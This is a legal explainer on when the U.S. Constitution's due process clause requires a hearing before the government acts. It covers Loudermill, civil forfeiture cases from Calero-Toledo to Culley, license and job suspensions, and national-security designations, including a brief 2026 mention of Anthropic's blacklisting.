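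Justice Brennan joined the Court's opinion on the prior hearing, but only because he read it as leaving Marshall's question open. He thought a chance to respond was enough for Loudermill and Donnelly because they wanted to argue about undisputed facts. But he believed an employee facing a false accusation or a mistaken record might need to produce other records or confront the accuser before an employer could have "reasonable grounds" to believe the charge.

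Justice Brennan dissented on the delay. Loudermill had claimed that the nine months his appeal took were a separate violation of due process. The majority replied that a delay could become unconstitutional "at some point", but that nine months was not automatically too long. It noted that Loudermill had not said what made his wait unreasonable, and that part of it came from the thoroughness of the procedure.

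Brennan pointed out that the courts had dismissed the claim before the commission had explained anything. Ohio law called for a hearing within 30 days, although the state's courts did not treat that limit as binding. Loudermill waited two and a half months for a hearing, then more than two months for the referee's recommendation, and then over three and a half months for the final decision. The commission rejected the recommendation without hearing new evidence. Brennan listed other states' deadlines and found none that allowed such a long delay. At oral argument, Wyman had blamed the delay on thousands of appeals and the holidays between November and January.

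Brennan had the stronger argument. The majority had required only a limited hearing before dismissal because a full one would follow, so it needed to know whether the full hearing came soon enough to make up for the first one's limits. Instead, it rejected the claim without finding out why the appeal had taken nine months.

Loudermill also argued that the accusation of dishonesty deprived him of liberty while he waited. Fertel said that Loudermill had to disclose the reason for his dismissal whenever he applied for another job. The Court rejected this claim in a footnote because Loudermill had not alleged that the board had published its reasons.

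## Why could a yacht be seized without warning but not a house?

In *Loudermill*, a short delay did the employer little harm. Delay can do the government more harm when it wants property that an owner could hide, sell or destroy in the meantime. This problem arises in civil forfeiture, a lawsuit in which the government tries to take ownership of property because of the property's connection with a crime. The government sues the property itself, which is why cases have names like *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property*, and it does not have to convict the owner. It often wants to seize the property before the court decides the case.

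### The yacht

In March 1971, the Pearson Yacht Leasing Company leased a pleasure yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. In May 1972, the authorities found marijuana on board and charged one of the lessees with a drug offense. Police seized the yacht on July 11 without warning the company or the lessees. They then notified the lessees, who had registered the yacht, and nobody challenged the seizure within the 15 days the law allowed. Puerto Rico kept the yacht, worth $19,800, for official use. The company had known nothing about the marijuana and learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent.

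A lower court relied on *Fuentes* and held that the company should have had notice and a hearing first. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, gave three reasons, which roughly matched the conditions for summary seizure in *Fuentes*:

- Seizing the yacht gave the courts power to hear the forfeiture case, which helped the government prevent further illegal use and enforce the criminal law.
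- An owner with advance warning could often move this kind of property to another jurisdiction, destroy it or hide it.
- Government officials had decided to seize the yacht, whereas in *Fuentes* private parties had started the process for their own benefit.

Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, asked why the police had needed to act so quickly when they had waited more than two months after finding the marijuana. As far as he knew, they had found a single marijuana cigarette. Brennan did not answer him, but Brennan was reasoning about what owners of boats and similar property could often do, not about this yacht in particular. The risk that this yacht would disappear was probably low, since one lessee had known since May that he faced charges and the yacht was still there in July.

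The Court also held that Puerto Rico could keep the yacht even though the company was innocent. It suggested that the result might be different for an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime.

### A house in Hawaii

When the Court decided *Calero-Toledo*, federal drug law allowed the forfeiture of movable property only. Congress added land and buildings in 1984.

On January 31, 1985, Hawaii police searched James Daniel Good's home and found about 89 pounds of marijuana, along with marijuana seeds, vials of hashish oil and drug equipment. Good pleaded guilty to a state drug offense about six months later. His sentence was a year in jail, five years' probation and a $1,000 fine, and he had to give up $3,187 in cash from the house.

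On August 8, 1989, four and a half years after the search, the federal government sued to forfeit the house and the four acres around it. Ten days later, a magistrate judge heard only the government's side and found probable cause to believe the property was subject to forfeiture. The evidence was an affidavit describing Good's conviction and what the police had found in 1985. On August 21, the government seized the property without warning Good. By then he was renting out the house for $900 a month. The government let the tenants stay but directed them to pay their rent to the US Marshal.

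The trial court ordered the forfeiture, but an appeals court held that the seizure violated due process. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed 5–4 in *Good*, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy.

### Why a warrant was not enough

The government argued that Good was due no further process because a magistrate had already found probable cause. It relied on *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), in which the Court had applied only the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures to decide what hearing a suspect must get after an arrest.

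Kennedy replied that a single government act can violate more than one constitutional right, so a seizure that satisfied the Fourth Amendment could still violate the Fifth. An arrest is also just the first stage of a criminal case, in which the accused has many other protections. The government had seized Good's house to assert ownership and control over it, not to preserve evidence, and the Court had applied due process to seizures of that kind in *Fuentes*, *Mitchell* and *Calero-Toledo*.

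Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, found it "paradoxical" that officials could jail a suspect before trial on a magistrate's one-sided finding but could not take a house on the same basis. This is a serious objection, since most people would consider a month in jail worse than losing a month's rent. Kennedy's point about later protections only partly answers it, because the owner of a seized house also gets a hearing later. The rest of Kennedy's opinion suggests a better answer, which is that advance notice could let a suspect flee but would not let an owner move a house.

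### What Good lost, and what a hearing could add

Kennedy then applied the *Mathews* factors, starting with Good's interest in the house. The seizure took away his rights to sell it, live in it, use it freely and collect rent, and it let the government evict the occupants or alter the building. Good kept only the right to ask for the property back "at some unscheduled future hearing". Kennedy considered this far worse than the loss of furniture in *Fuentes* or the lien in *Doehr*. The government argued that Good was not living in the house and had lost only $900 a month, but Kennedy answered that the rent was a significant part of the house's economic value. He applied the ruling to all land and buildings, including unoccupied ones.

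The risk of error came mainly from a defense that the magistrate did not have to consider. Under the 1984 law, owners could keep their property if the crime had happened without their knowledge or consent. But the magistrate had to decide only whether there was probable cause to believe that someone had used the property, or intended to use it, for a serious drug crime. A landlord whose tenant sold drugs could therefore lose a building before he could say he knew nothing about it. Federal courts were so busy with civil cases that he might then wait many months for a hearing.

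Good had pleaded guilty, so he was not an innocent owner. But Kennedy wrote that "[f]air procedures are not confined to the innocent" and that the Court was deciding whether the seizure was legal, not whether the government had a strong case. As in *Mathews*, the Court judged the procedure by how it worked in general, which this time helped the person who wanted a hearing.

Even a guilty owner may have a valid argument against forfeiture. Earlier in 1993, the Court had held in *Austin v. United States* that the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits this kind of forfeiture. An owner could therefore admit the crime and argue that losing a house was too severe a punishment for it.

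### The government's financial stake

Kennedy thought it especially important to hear from both sides because the government stood to make money from the forfeiture. He quoted a 1990 memo in which the Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to increase forfeitures during the last three months of the fiscal year. The Justice Department had projected $470 million in forfeiture income, and the Attorney General warned that the department had to "significantly increase production to reach our budget target".

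The memo shows that prosecutors had a reason to pursue forfeitures apart from the merits of each case, though it came after the seizure of Good's house and so cannot show why they wanted that property. That incentive also weakens one of Brennan's reasons in *Calero-Toledo*. He had contrasted government officials with self-interested private parties, but Puerto Rico ended up with a yacht for its own use. In *Good*, the government looked more like the creditors in *Fuentes* because it too stood to gain from the seizure. A court has less reason to suspect self-interest when an agency gains nothing from its own order.

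### Could something milder have worked?

For the last *Mathews* factor, Kennedy asked whether the government had a pressing need to seize the house before the hearing. In *Calero-Toledo*, the government had needed to seize the yacht to bring it under the court's control and keep it from disappearing. The old rule that a forfeiture case must begin with a seizure came from early cases about ships and other movable property. Officials can bring land under the court's control without seizing it, by posting a notice on the property and leaving the court papers with the occupant.

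The government still had legitimate reasons to protect the property until the case ended. Kennedy identified three risks and named a milder measure for each:

- To prevent a sale, the government can file a *lis pendens* to warn buyers about the lawsuit.
- To prevent destruction, it can ask for a restraining order. A court can issue one *ex parte* if there is evidence that the owner is likely to destroy the property.
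- To prevent further crime, it can use ordinary search and arrest warrants.

The government's policy of leaving occupants in place also suggested that it did not usually fear the property would be destroyed. Kennedy thought a prior hearing would create little extra work, because owners were already entitled to a hearing before they finally lost their property. The government would only have to wait for that hearing before seizing the property.

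The government must show exigent circumstances to seize land before a hearing. In *Doehr*, evidence that the owner was about to sell or mortgage his house would have been enough for a private plaintiff. Under *Good*, the government must also show that a *lis pendens*, a restraining order or a bond would not be enough to prevent the sale, destruction or continued illegal use of the property.

The government made no such showing about Good. The four and a half years between the search and the seizure would have made urgency hard to prove, though Kennedy did not rely on that delay.

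### History and the warrant

Rehnquist thought the majority had ignored more than a century of practice. In *Dobbins's Distillery v. United States* (1878), the Court upheld the forfeiture of a distillery and its land after officials seized them on a warrant issued without hearing from the owner. In *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), a tax case, the Court unanimously held that the government could postpone a court hearing when only property was at stake, provided the later hearing was adequate. The Court had designed the *Mathews* factors for modern benefit programs, which had no comparable history, and Rehnquist saw no reason to apply them to forfeiture.

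Kennedy answered that the older cases depended on the government's urgent need for revenue. In 1902, taxes on liquor, customs and tobacco raised $479 million of the federal government's $653 million. Justice Clarence Thomas, who also dissented, doubted that collecting money promptly had mattered more a century earlier than it did in 1993. His doubt was reasonable, but Kennedy also had evidence that the government could manage without summary seizures. By the time of *Phillips*, tax law gave people a chance to be heard by an administrative board before the government took their property, unless waiting would put the tax at risk.

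Justice O'Connor focused on the facts of Good's case: a magistrate had issued a warrant, Good already had a conviction, and nobody had to move out. At a prior hearing, the government would only have had to show probable cause again, and she thought Good was unlikely to change the result. She also argued that his crime had already transferred his rights in the property to the government, subject to a court's confirmation. On this view, the government, unlike DiGiovanni in *Doehr*, had an existing interest in the property. But the government has that interest only if it is right about the crime and the owner has no defense, and a hearing would decide those questions.

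O'Connor also objected to the distinction between land and movable property. In *Calero-Toledo*, the risk that the yacht would disappear was only one of three reasons for allowing seizure without warning, and an owner can destroy a building too. A restraining order cannot physically stop someone from burning down a house. Still, an owner who hopes to keep a house has little reason to burn it, while the owner of a yacht can keep it by sailing it away.

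She also expected the ruling to be expensive, because few owners contested forfeitures at the time and she thought a prior hearing would encourage more to do so. Kennedy's argument that the hearing would simply come earlier does not fully answer this, because the number of hearings might rise, though neither of them estimated by how much.

Thomas shared some of the majority's concerns. He was "disturbed" by how much property the government could take under the 1984 law, and thought that in another case the Court might need to reconsider its deference to such laws. But he saw no purpose in a prior hearing for Good, whose conviction had already given him notice.

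### What does the owner get if the government seizes first anyway?

In April 1993, eight months before the decision in *Good*, federal officials obtained an ex parte warrant to seize Robert Richardson's home in Atlanta, which they believed he had bought and developed with drug money. Two weeks later they filed a forfeiture suit and a *lis pendens*. In June, a deputy marshal posted another warrant at the house, but the government did not change the locks or make anyone leave. The trial court later ordered the forfeiture.

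In *United States v. 408 Peyton Road* (1997), three judges of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia and neighboring states, held that the seizure had violated due process. They ordered the trial court to dismiss the case but left the government free to sue again. The full court then withdrew that decision and reheard the appeal.

In *United States v. 408 Peyton Road* (1998), the full Eleventh Circuit agreed that Richardson should have had a prior hearing. The government argued that no hearing was needed because it never took physical control of the house. The court replied that the warrant authorized the government to take control, which impaired Richardson's control over his home even if officials chose not to act on it. The court relied partly on *Doehr*, where the owner had also stayed in his house.

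But the full court rejected dismissal as the remedy. If the government proves its case at a proper hearing, the owner recovers only the rent or other income that the government received from the property during the illegal seizure. Richardson's house had been his marital home and had produced no rent, so he recovered nothing and the forfeiture stood.

Judge Birch, joined by one colleague, called this a "phantom penalty" that would do little to restrain overzealous prosecutors. The majority's rule makes sense as compensation, since Richardson would have lost the house even if the government had followed correct procedure. Dismissal might only have delayed that loss. But Birch was right about deterrence, because officials who expect to win risk almost nothing by skipping the hearing when the owner lives in the house.

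Other appeals courts had also disagreed about the remedy. The Eleventh Circuit said most of them agreed with it, though the Ninth and Tenth Circuits also barred the government from using evidence gained through the illegal seizure. The Eighth Circuit still required dismissal.

The government sometimes cannot return property that it seized in violation of due process. In a 2001 Eleventh Circuit case, a mortgage lender had foreclosed on the seized real estate by the time the forfeiture case was dismissed, so the court had to work out a remedy.

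*Good* required only a hearing before the government seized land, but Congress gave landowners more protection in April 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil forfeiture of real property*, the government may not seize land, evict the occupants or otherwise deprive them of the use of the property until a court has ordered its forfeiture, unless an exception in that section applies. It can still file a *lis pendens*, or get a court order to enter and make an inventory.

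### Cars after *Culley*

In February 2019, Alabama police stopped a car that Halima Culley had lent to her son, a college student, and found marijuana and a loaded handgun. Four days later, police elsewhere in the state found methamphetamine in a car that Lena Sutton had lent to a friend. Police arrested both drivers and seized both cars. The state filed a forfeiture suit within two weeks of each seizure.

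Both women eventually got their cars back as innocent owners, Sutton after about 15 months and Culley after 20. They caused some of the delay themselves. Culley took six months to answer the state's complaint, and another year to ask the court to rule that she was innocent.

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the two women who sued accepted that police could seize a car without a prior hearing. They argued that an owner should get a preliminary hearing soon after the seizure to decide whether the police could keep the car until the forfeiture case ended. The Court ruled against them 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing, but no separate hearing before it. To judge timeliness, courts consider the length of the delay, its cause, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and whether the delay harmed the owner's case.

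Kavanaugh relied on two customs cases from the 1980s and on similar laws dating back to the first federal forfeiture statute in 1789. He doubted that the *Mathews* factors would change the result, because an extra hearing would interfere with police work between the seizure and the forfeiture hearing. Alabama and its supporters had said this work included finding others with a claim to the property and coordinating with criminal cases.

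Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the reasoning in *Good* applied equally to cars. Car owners might be innocent too, and in 32 states and the federal system the proceeds went to the agencies that made the seizures. A person who loses a car may also be unable to get to work. Kavanaugh replied that the Court in *Good* had emphasized that land cannot be moved or hidden.

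The U.S. Supreme Court kept the distinction between land and movable property, and *Culley* made it more important. A state must ordinarily hold a hearing before it seizes land. It can seize a car immediately if the owner could otherwise remove, destroy or hide it, and after *Culley* it can also keep the car until the forfeiture hearing without having a judge review the seizure earlier. In *Mitchell*, a prompt hearing after the seizure helped make up for the lack of one before it. Car owners have no constitutional right to such a prompt hearing, although a state may provide one. Alabama changed its law in 2021 to let innocent owners request an expedited hearing.

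The risk that a car will disappear is a good reason to seize it without warning, but a weaker reason to keep it for months. Once the car is in a police lot, the owner cannot hide it. The state may still worry that an owner who gets it back early will sell it or use it for another crime. But Alabama already accepted some of that risk by returning cars to owners who posted a bond for double the car's value. Kennedy had asked in *Good* whether a milder measure would protect the government's interests, but Kavanaugh did not ask this about Alabama.

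Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned how much the history of forfeiture could justify. Early forfeiture laws mostly concerned ships, customs and taxes. Once a ship left port, American courts often could not reach its crew or owners, so seizing the ship might be the only way to enforce the law. He doubted that this reasoning applied to the many modern cases in which the government can bring the wrongdoer to court. He also noted that federal forfeitures had brought in $2.5 billion in 2018. Counting the dissenters, five justices had now expressed doubts about modern forfeiture practices.

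The majority said it was deciding only whether due process required a separate preliminary hearing in civil forfeiture. It did not decide whether officials may seize movable property first when the owner is unlikely to move it, or how the distinction would apply to property unlike a house or a car, such as the stored numbers that make up an AI model.

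## What separates these cases from those where the hearing could come later?

The risk that property will disappear cannot be the only difference between *Goldberg*, *Loudermill* and *Good* and the cases where the hearing could come later. An owner can sail a yacht away before the government takes it, but the Supreme Court has also let officials suspend drivers, a racehorse trainer, a bank president and a police officer without a prior hearing, even though nobody can hide a job or a professional license.

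### Four suspensions without a prior hearing

On the evening of May 15, 1976, a motorcycle hit the back of Donald Montrym's car in Acton, Massachusetts. A police officer reported that Montrym had glassy eyes, slurred speech and a strong smell of alcohol, and arrested him for drunk driving. Montrym refused a breath test at the station. About 20 minutes later, after talking to a lawyer, he asked for one, but the police declined to give it.

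The officer reported the refusal under oath, and a second officer who had witnessed the refusal also signed the report. State law then required the Registrar of Motor Vehicles to suspend Montrym's license for 90 days. The Registrar did so on June 7, five days after a court dismissed the drunk-driving charge. Montrym could have asked for a hearing at a registry office the day he gave up his license, but he appealed to a different board and then sued.

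In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger thought the officer's report was reliable, because police are trained observers and face criminal penalties for lying in such reports. Montrym admitted that he had first refused the test, so Burger thought the dispute was mainly over the legal effect of his later request to take it. Burger also thought prior hearings would encourage drivers to refuse the test and demand a hearing to cause delay. Drunk drivers had accounted for 283 of the state's 884 traffic deaths in 1975.

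Justice Stewart, dissenting, pointed to a factual dispute that Burger had mentioned only in a footnote. The police had to warn drivers that they would lose their licenses if they refused the test. The officer swore that he had given this warning, and Montrym denied it. Stewart also doubted that the state was trying to remove drunk drivers from the road quickly, since a driver who took the test and failed it kept his license. The suspension notice did not mention the same-day hearing to which Montrym was entitled.

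The same year, the Court heard the case of John Barchi, who trained a harness racehorse named Be Alert. The horse finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York on June 22, 1976, and a urine test found a drug in its system. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim. But New York presumed that a trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he could show otherwise. The racing authorities suspended him for 15 days, starting July 10.

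In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a trainer before a hearing if it had probable cause, and that the test result and the presumption were enough to establish it. Barchi had also told investigators his side before the suspension. But he won because state law set no deadline for holding a hearing after the suspension and gave the racing board another 30 days after the hearing to decide. He could easily have served the full 15 days before the state had to prove anything.

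In December 1986, a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, on charges of making false statements to the bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without first hearing from him. He asked for an immediate hearing, and the agency scheduled one for 19 days later, but he sued before it took place.

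In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension of an indicted bank official without a prior hearing. Justice Stevens wrote that the government may postpone a hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if it has an important interest and "a substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". Protecting depositors and public confidence in banks was important enough, and the indictment provided the assurance. Mallen had accepted that he had no right to a prior hearing, so the parties argued only about the later one.

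Richard Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, a state university in Pennsylvania. On August 26, 1992, state police arrested him during a drug raid at a friend's home and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. The charges lasted less than a week, but the university did not hear his side until September 18. Even then, it did not tell him that the police had reported that he confessed. It demoted him to groundskeeper, though he eventually received back pay for the suspension at his police salary.

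In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the university did not have to hear Homar before suspending him without pay. Justice Scalia reasoned that a temporary loss of pay was fairly small compared with dismissal, as long as a hearing followed soon enough. A prior hearing would have checked that the university had reasonable grounds for the suspension, and the arrest and charge had already established that. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether a hearing on September 18 was soon enough.

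### Threats to health and safety

The Court has given officials the most freedom to act before a hearing when they are protecting the public. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it upheld a city's power to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered unfit to eat. The owner could sue for damages afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let officials immediately stop mining that endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

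*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) allowed a later hearing even though federal officials did not claim that the product was dangerous. They had seized shipments of a food supplement because they thought its labeling misled buyers. The Court held that the company's hearing could wait until the court case that followed each seizure.

### How much did the person lose?

Severity of hardship alone does not separate the two groups of cases. It explains *Goldberg*, but the Court also required a prior hearing in *Fuentes*, where the property was a stove and a stereo. Homar lost his pay without a prior hearing, even though the Court had acknowledged in *Mallen* that taking away someone's livelihood is a severe loss.

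Permanence doesn't explain all of these cases, though it might explain why Loudermill was entitled to a prior hearing and Homar was not. Scalia argued that a dismissed employee's best chance to ask for leniency comes before the dismissal, while a suspended employee can still ask later. But the Court required a prior hearing in *Fuentes*, where the seizure was, at least in theory, temporary. It also let Chicago destroy food without a prior hearing, even though the destruction was permanent.

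The distinction between temporary and permanent deprivations is also not always clear. Stewart pointed out in *Montrym* that a later hearing can shorten a license suspension but cannot restore the days already lost. A driver who loses a job during the first week may never get it back.

Loss of physical possession does not separate the two groups of cases. The Court required a prior hearing in *Fuentes*, where people lost possession of their goods, but also in *Doehr*, where Doehr stayed in his home. In *Calero-Toledo*, it allowed the government to seize a company's yacht without a prior hearing.

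### Who made the accusation, and what was in dispute?

In *Fuentes*, *Di-Chem* and *Doehr*, a private party used the state's power for its own benefit. Rehnquist argued in his *Good* dissent that this was why the debtor or homeowner had won in *Fuentes* and *Doehr*, and that neither case applied when the government itself seized property. The majority disagreed and required a hearing for Good. The Court had also ruled against public agencies in *Goldberg* and *Loudermill*, and in *Mitchell* it let a private seller have goods seized before a hearing.

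A narrower version of this explanation is that the Court distrusts any accuser who stands to gain. That would cover *Good*, where the government had a financial interest, but it fits *Loudermill* less well because nothing suggests that the Cleveland school board would profit from dismissing a guard.

The need for live testimony is a better guide to what kind of hearing someone gets than to when it happens. It helps explain why welfare recipients could speak in person and disability recipients could only write. But Montrym and the officer gave conflicting accounts of their conversation, and the Court still let the state suspend his license first. In *Barchi*, Justice White wrote that a state with probable cause did not have to resolve questions of credibility before a suspension. Good had pleaded guilty, so there was little for witnesses to dispute about his crime, yet the Court required a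 hearing before the government seized his property.

### Could the government wait?

The Court found no urgency in *Good*, while urgency explains why the hearing could come later for the yacht and the dangerous mine. But the Court has sometimes accepted a general claim of urgency when officials did not seem to be in a hurry. The FDIC waited 41 days after Mallen's indictment to suspend him. It had also held long hearings the previous fall on whether to suspend him for misconduct, but they ended without a decision when the judge withdrew. In *Cold Storage*, the company said its poultry would keep for three months, long enough for a hearing, but the Court did not think the city had to wait.

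*Mathews* also seems to lack urgency, because the government mainly wanted to save money, but Eldridge could see the agency's reasons and answer them in writing before his payments stopped. Stewart stressed this opportunity in *Montrym*, where the Registrar acted on the police report alone. *Mathews* therefore does not show that an agency can skip a prior hearing to save money.

The availability of milder measures mattered in *Good*, and in *Loudermill* the Court suggested suspending a dangerous employee with pay. Homar's lawyers argued that his university could have done that too. Scalia replied that the paid suspension described in *Loudermill* was just one way to avoid the problem, and that taxpayers did not have to fund leave for someone charged with a felony. In *Montrym*, Burger similarly thought it did not matter that the state could protect drivers by other means.

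### Could a later hearing repair the loss?

The Court counted a weak later remedy against the procedures in *Fuentes* and *Di-Chem*, and a strong one helped justify the procedure in *Mitchell*. But in *Doehr*, the Court required a hearing first even though it assumed that a prompt later hearing was available, along with double damages in some cases.

*Barchi* also shows that a weak later remedy does not always lead to a prior hearing. The Court required New York to hear trainers quickly after suspending them, rather than beforehand. White saw no reason for the state to delay once it had suspended a trainer, since it too had an interest in finding out whether its races were honest.

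### What the suspension cases have in common

None of these explanations is enough on its own, but two features appear repeatedly in the cases where officials could act before a hearing. One is that the grounds for acting did not rest entirely on the word of the official or creditor who wanted to act. In *Mallen*, a grand jury had found probable cause, and in *Homar*, a different police force had made the arrest and brought the charge.

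An indictment also matters apart from guilt because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Mallen*, depositors may lose confidence in a bank when its president is indicted. Even if he showed at a hearing that he was probably innocent, he would still be under indictment. In *Good*, the conviction proved the crime but did not show that the government needed to take the house immediately. An independent finding best supports postponing the hearing when it establishes the fact that makes quick action necessary.

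Some facts are also easy to check without an independent body. Pennsylvania claimed that an order from its governor required the university to suspend any employee charged with a felony. Scalia said that if this was correct, a prior hearing would only have had to decide whether the charge existed. The police report in *Montrym* is a weaker example because, although its main facts were simple, both signatures came from officers in the department that had made the arrest.

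The other common feature is a prompt later hearing. In *Mallen*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that how long the government can make someone wait depends on the harm caused by the delay, the government's reason for it and the chance that the first decision was wrong. Mallen would have received a decision within 90 days of asking for a hearing. Stevens thought this was acceptable because an agency forced to hurry might resolve its doubts by leaving the suspension in place. In *Barchi*, a much shorter wait was too long because the suspension lasted only 15 days.

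The acceptable delay before a hearing can also change with events. Once prosecutors dropped the charges against Homar, the university had lost much of its basis for suspending him. The U.S. Supreme Court said the risk of error had then "increased substantially", but the university took another 17 days to hear him.

| Case | Who wanted to act | Reason to act first | Support beyond that party's word | Later hearing | Prior hearing required? |
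|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sniadach* | Creditor | None shown | None | Months later | Yes |
| *Goldberg* | City | Saving money | None | Due within weeks, often late | Yes, in person |
| *Fuentes* | Sellers | None shown | None | At trial, or only if the buyer sued | Yes |
| *Di-Chem* | Creditor | Unexplained fear of losing the money | None | No early hearing | Yes, or other safeguards |
| *Loudermill* | School board | None shown | Court record | Nine months to a decision | Yes, a chance to respond |
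| *Doehr* | Person suing | None shown | None | Prompt, according to the state | Yes |
| *Good* | Federal government | None shown | Conviction and warrant | Possibly many months | Yes |
| *Mathews* | Federal agency | Saving money | Medical reports | More than a year | A written reply was enough |
| *Mitchell* | Seller | Buyer could transfer the goods | Documents a judge reviewed | Immediate, on request | No |
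| *Calero-Toledo* | Police | Yacht could leave | Criminal charge against a lessee | In the forfeiture case | No |
| *Montrym* | State | Road safety | Report signed by two officers | Same day, on request | No |
| *Barchi* | Racing authorities | Honest racing | Drug test | No deadline | No, but a prompt later one |
| *Mallen* | FDIC | Confidence in banks | Indictment | Decision within 90 days | No |
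| *Homar* | University | Confidence in police | Arrest and felony charge | After 23 days | No |
| *Cold Storage* | City | Unsafe food | None | Lawsuit for damages | No |
| *Ewing* | Federal officials | Misleading labels | None | In the seizure case | No |
| *Hodel* | Federal officials | Danger from mining | None | Answer within five days | No |

### The combination that fits best

The cases best fit a two-part rule. Officials or creditors can act before a hearing if they have a specific reason not to wait and reliable support for the facts they allege. They must then offer a hearing soon enough to limit the harm of a mistake.

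This rule accounts for all seven cases in which the Court required a prior hearing. In *Good* and *Loudermill*, the government had documents to support its case but no reason to hurry. In *Doehr*, DiGiovanni had no reason to hurry and no support for his account of the fight. The rule also explains why Barchi lost his claim to a prior hearing but won his claim to a later one.

This distinction also fits the earlier driver's license cases. In *Dixon*, past convictions had already settled the facts. In *Bell*, fault was still in dispute, and the Court did not treat the suspension as an urgent safety measure.

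The rule fits the health and safety cases less well. Chicago's inspectors had only their own judgment that the poultry was bad, and the owner got no prompt hearing. The Court seems to accept weaker evidence when failing to seize something harmful could make people ill. That does not explain *Ewing*, where officials worried about misleading claims. *Calero-Toledo* and *Culley* are also exceptions, because the owners had no right to a prompt hearing before the forfeiture case.

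A larger problem is deciding what counts as a reason not to wait. If Massachusetts had needed to show an urgent need to get Montrym off the road that night, it would probably have lost. It won because the Court also counted the value of pressuring other drivers to take the test. The rule predicts the result in *Montrym* only if a court accepts such pressure as a reason not to wait.

### Why critics say the balance can support either result

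*Good* shows how much depends on the way a judge describes each interest. Justice O'Connor agreed with the majority that the *Mathews* factors provided an appropriate way to analyze the case, but she reached the opposite result:

- Kennedy described the private interest as control over a home. O'Connor described it as lost rent, and called the intrusion "minimal".
- Kennedy measured the risk of error for owners in general. O'Connor measured it for Good alone.
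- Kennedy counted only the government's interest in seizing the house before a hearing. O'Connor also counted its interest in enforcing the drug laws.

Each description was accurate. The *Mathews* factors include no rule for choosing which one to use, so a judge's choice of description can decide the case before the judge weighs the factors.

The majority opinions in *Montrym* and *Good*, each decided by a single vote, differ in the same way. Burger gave weight to highway safety as a whole, while Kennedy refused to count the general interest in forfeiture. Massachusetts would have had to explain why it could not hear Montrym first if the Court had followed Kennedy's approach in his case, and the government could have argued in *Good* that quick seizures deter drug dealing if Burger's had applied there.

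Stewart also objected to counting administrative costs. A prior hearing almost always costs something, so a court that gives cost enough weight can justify skipping one in nearly any case. In *Montrym*, he objected to the argument that prior hearings would make drivers less willing to take the test, because he thought a state should not be able to use the lack of a hearing to pressure people into cooperating.

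In *Good*, Rehnquist would have followed historical practice instead of the *Mathews* factors. That approach would make some results easier to predict, but it would also preserve old procedures whose original reasons may no longer apply, and it would give little help with a new kind of deprivation.

The criticism is strongest in closely divided cases. The justices were unanimous in *Mallen* and *Homar*, where someone outside the agency had already brought a serious criminal charge, and in *Doehr*, where a private party had offered little more than his own account. The factors are less helpful when the government has good evidence but only a general reason to hurry.

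## Does the rule hold when the government invokes national security?

National security is the strongest general reason officials can give for acting before a hearing. The Supreme Court had long treated wartime seizures as an exception, but none of the seven cases in which it required a prior hearing involved a security claim. Lower federal courts have had to decide whether officials may skip the hearing whenever a decision concerns security, or only if they show why that decision could not wait.

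Courts have mostly required the government to make a showing specific to the case, even when it invokes national security. In August 2026, two courts applied that approach to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, and Anthropic, an American AI developer, both of which the Defense Department had blacklisted. Anthropic lost in September before a different panel of the court that had ruled for Hesai.

### Terrorist lists, frozen money and wind farms

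In 2001, the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge from two groups that the Secretary of State had designated together as one foreign terrorist organization. The Secretary argued that she could hear from them afterwards, because the decision concerned national security and she had relied on sensitive information. The court disagreed in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, a ruling that Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, later summarized and applied. Once the Secretary had tentatively decided on a designation, she had to:

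- tell the groups that she intended to make it;
- give them the unclassified material she planned to rely on;
- let them answer that material, at least in writing.

In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the Secretary of State had to give two groups notice and a chance to respond before designating them foreign terrorist organizations, unless she made a "showing of particularized need" to do so later. As an example of such a need, the court cited its 1988 decision letting the government close the Palestine Information Office, a foreign mission, without an advance hearing because international relations were so volatile. But the court did not see how telling these two groups about a planned designation would harm American foreign policy.

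The hearing for groups designated as terrorist organizations is closer to the one in *Loudermill* than the one in *Goldberg*. The groups could not question witnesses, speak to the Secretary of State, or see classified evidence, but the government had to show them the unclassified evidence in time for them to answer it. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which had asked the State Department to take it off the terrorist list. The organization had submitted its own evidence, but it could not see the unclassified record against it until the Secretary had denied its request.

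In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a freeze on the assets of an Oregon charity that the government had linked to terrorism. The court accepted that the risk of "asset flight" could justify freezing assets without notice. Money in a bank account is even easier to move than the yacht in *Calero-Toledo*. But that risk excuses only the lack of advance notice, since an owner cannot move frozen money. The court faulted the Treasury for not properly explaining its reasons to the charity, although it found the error harmless.

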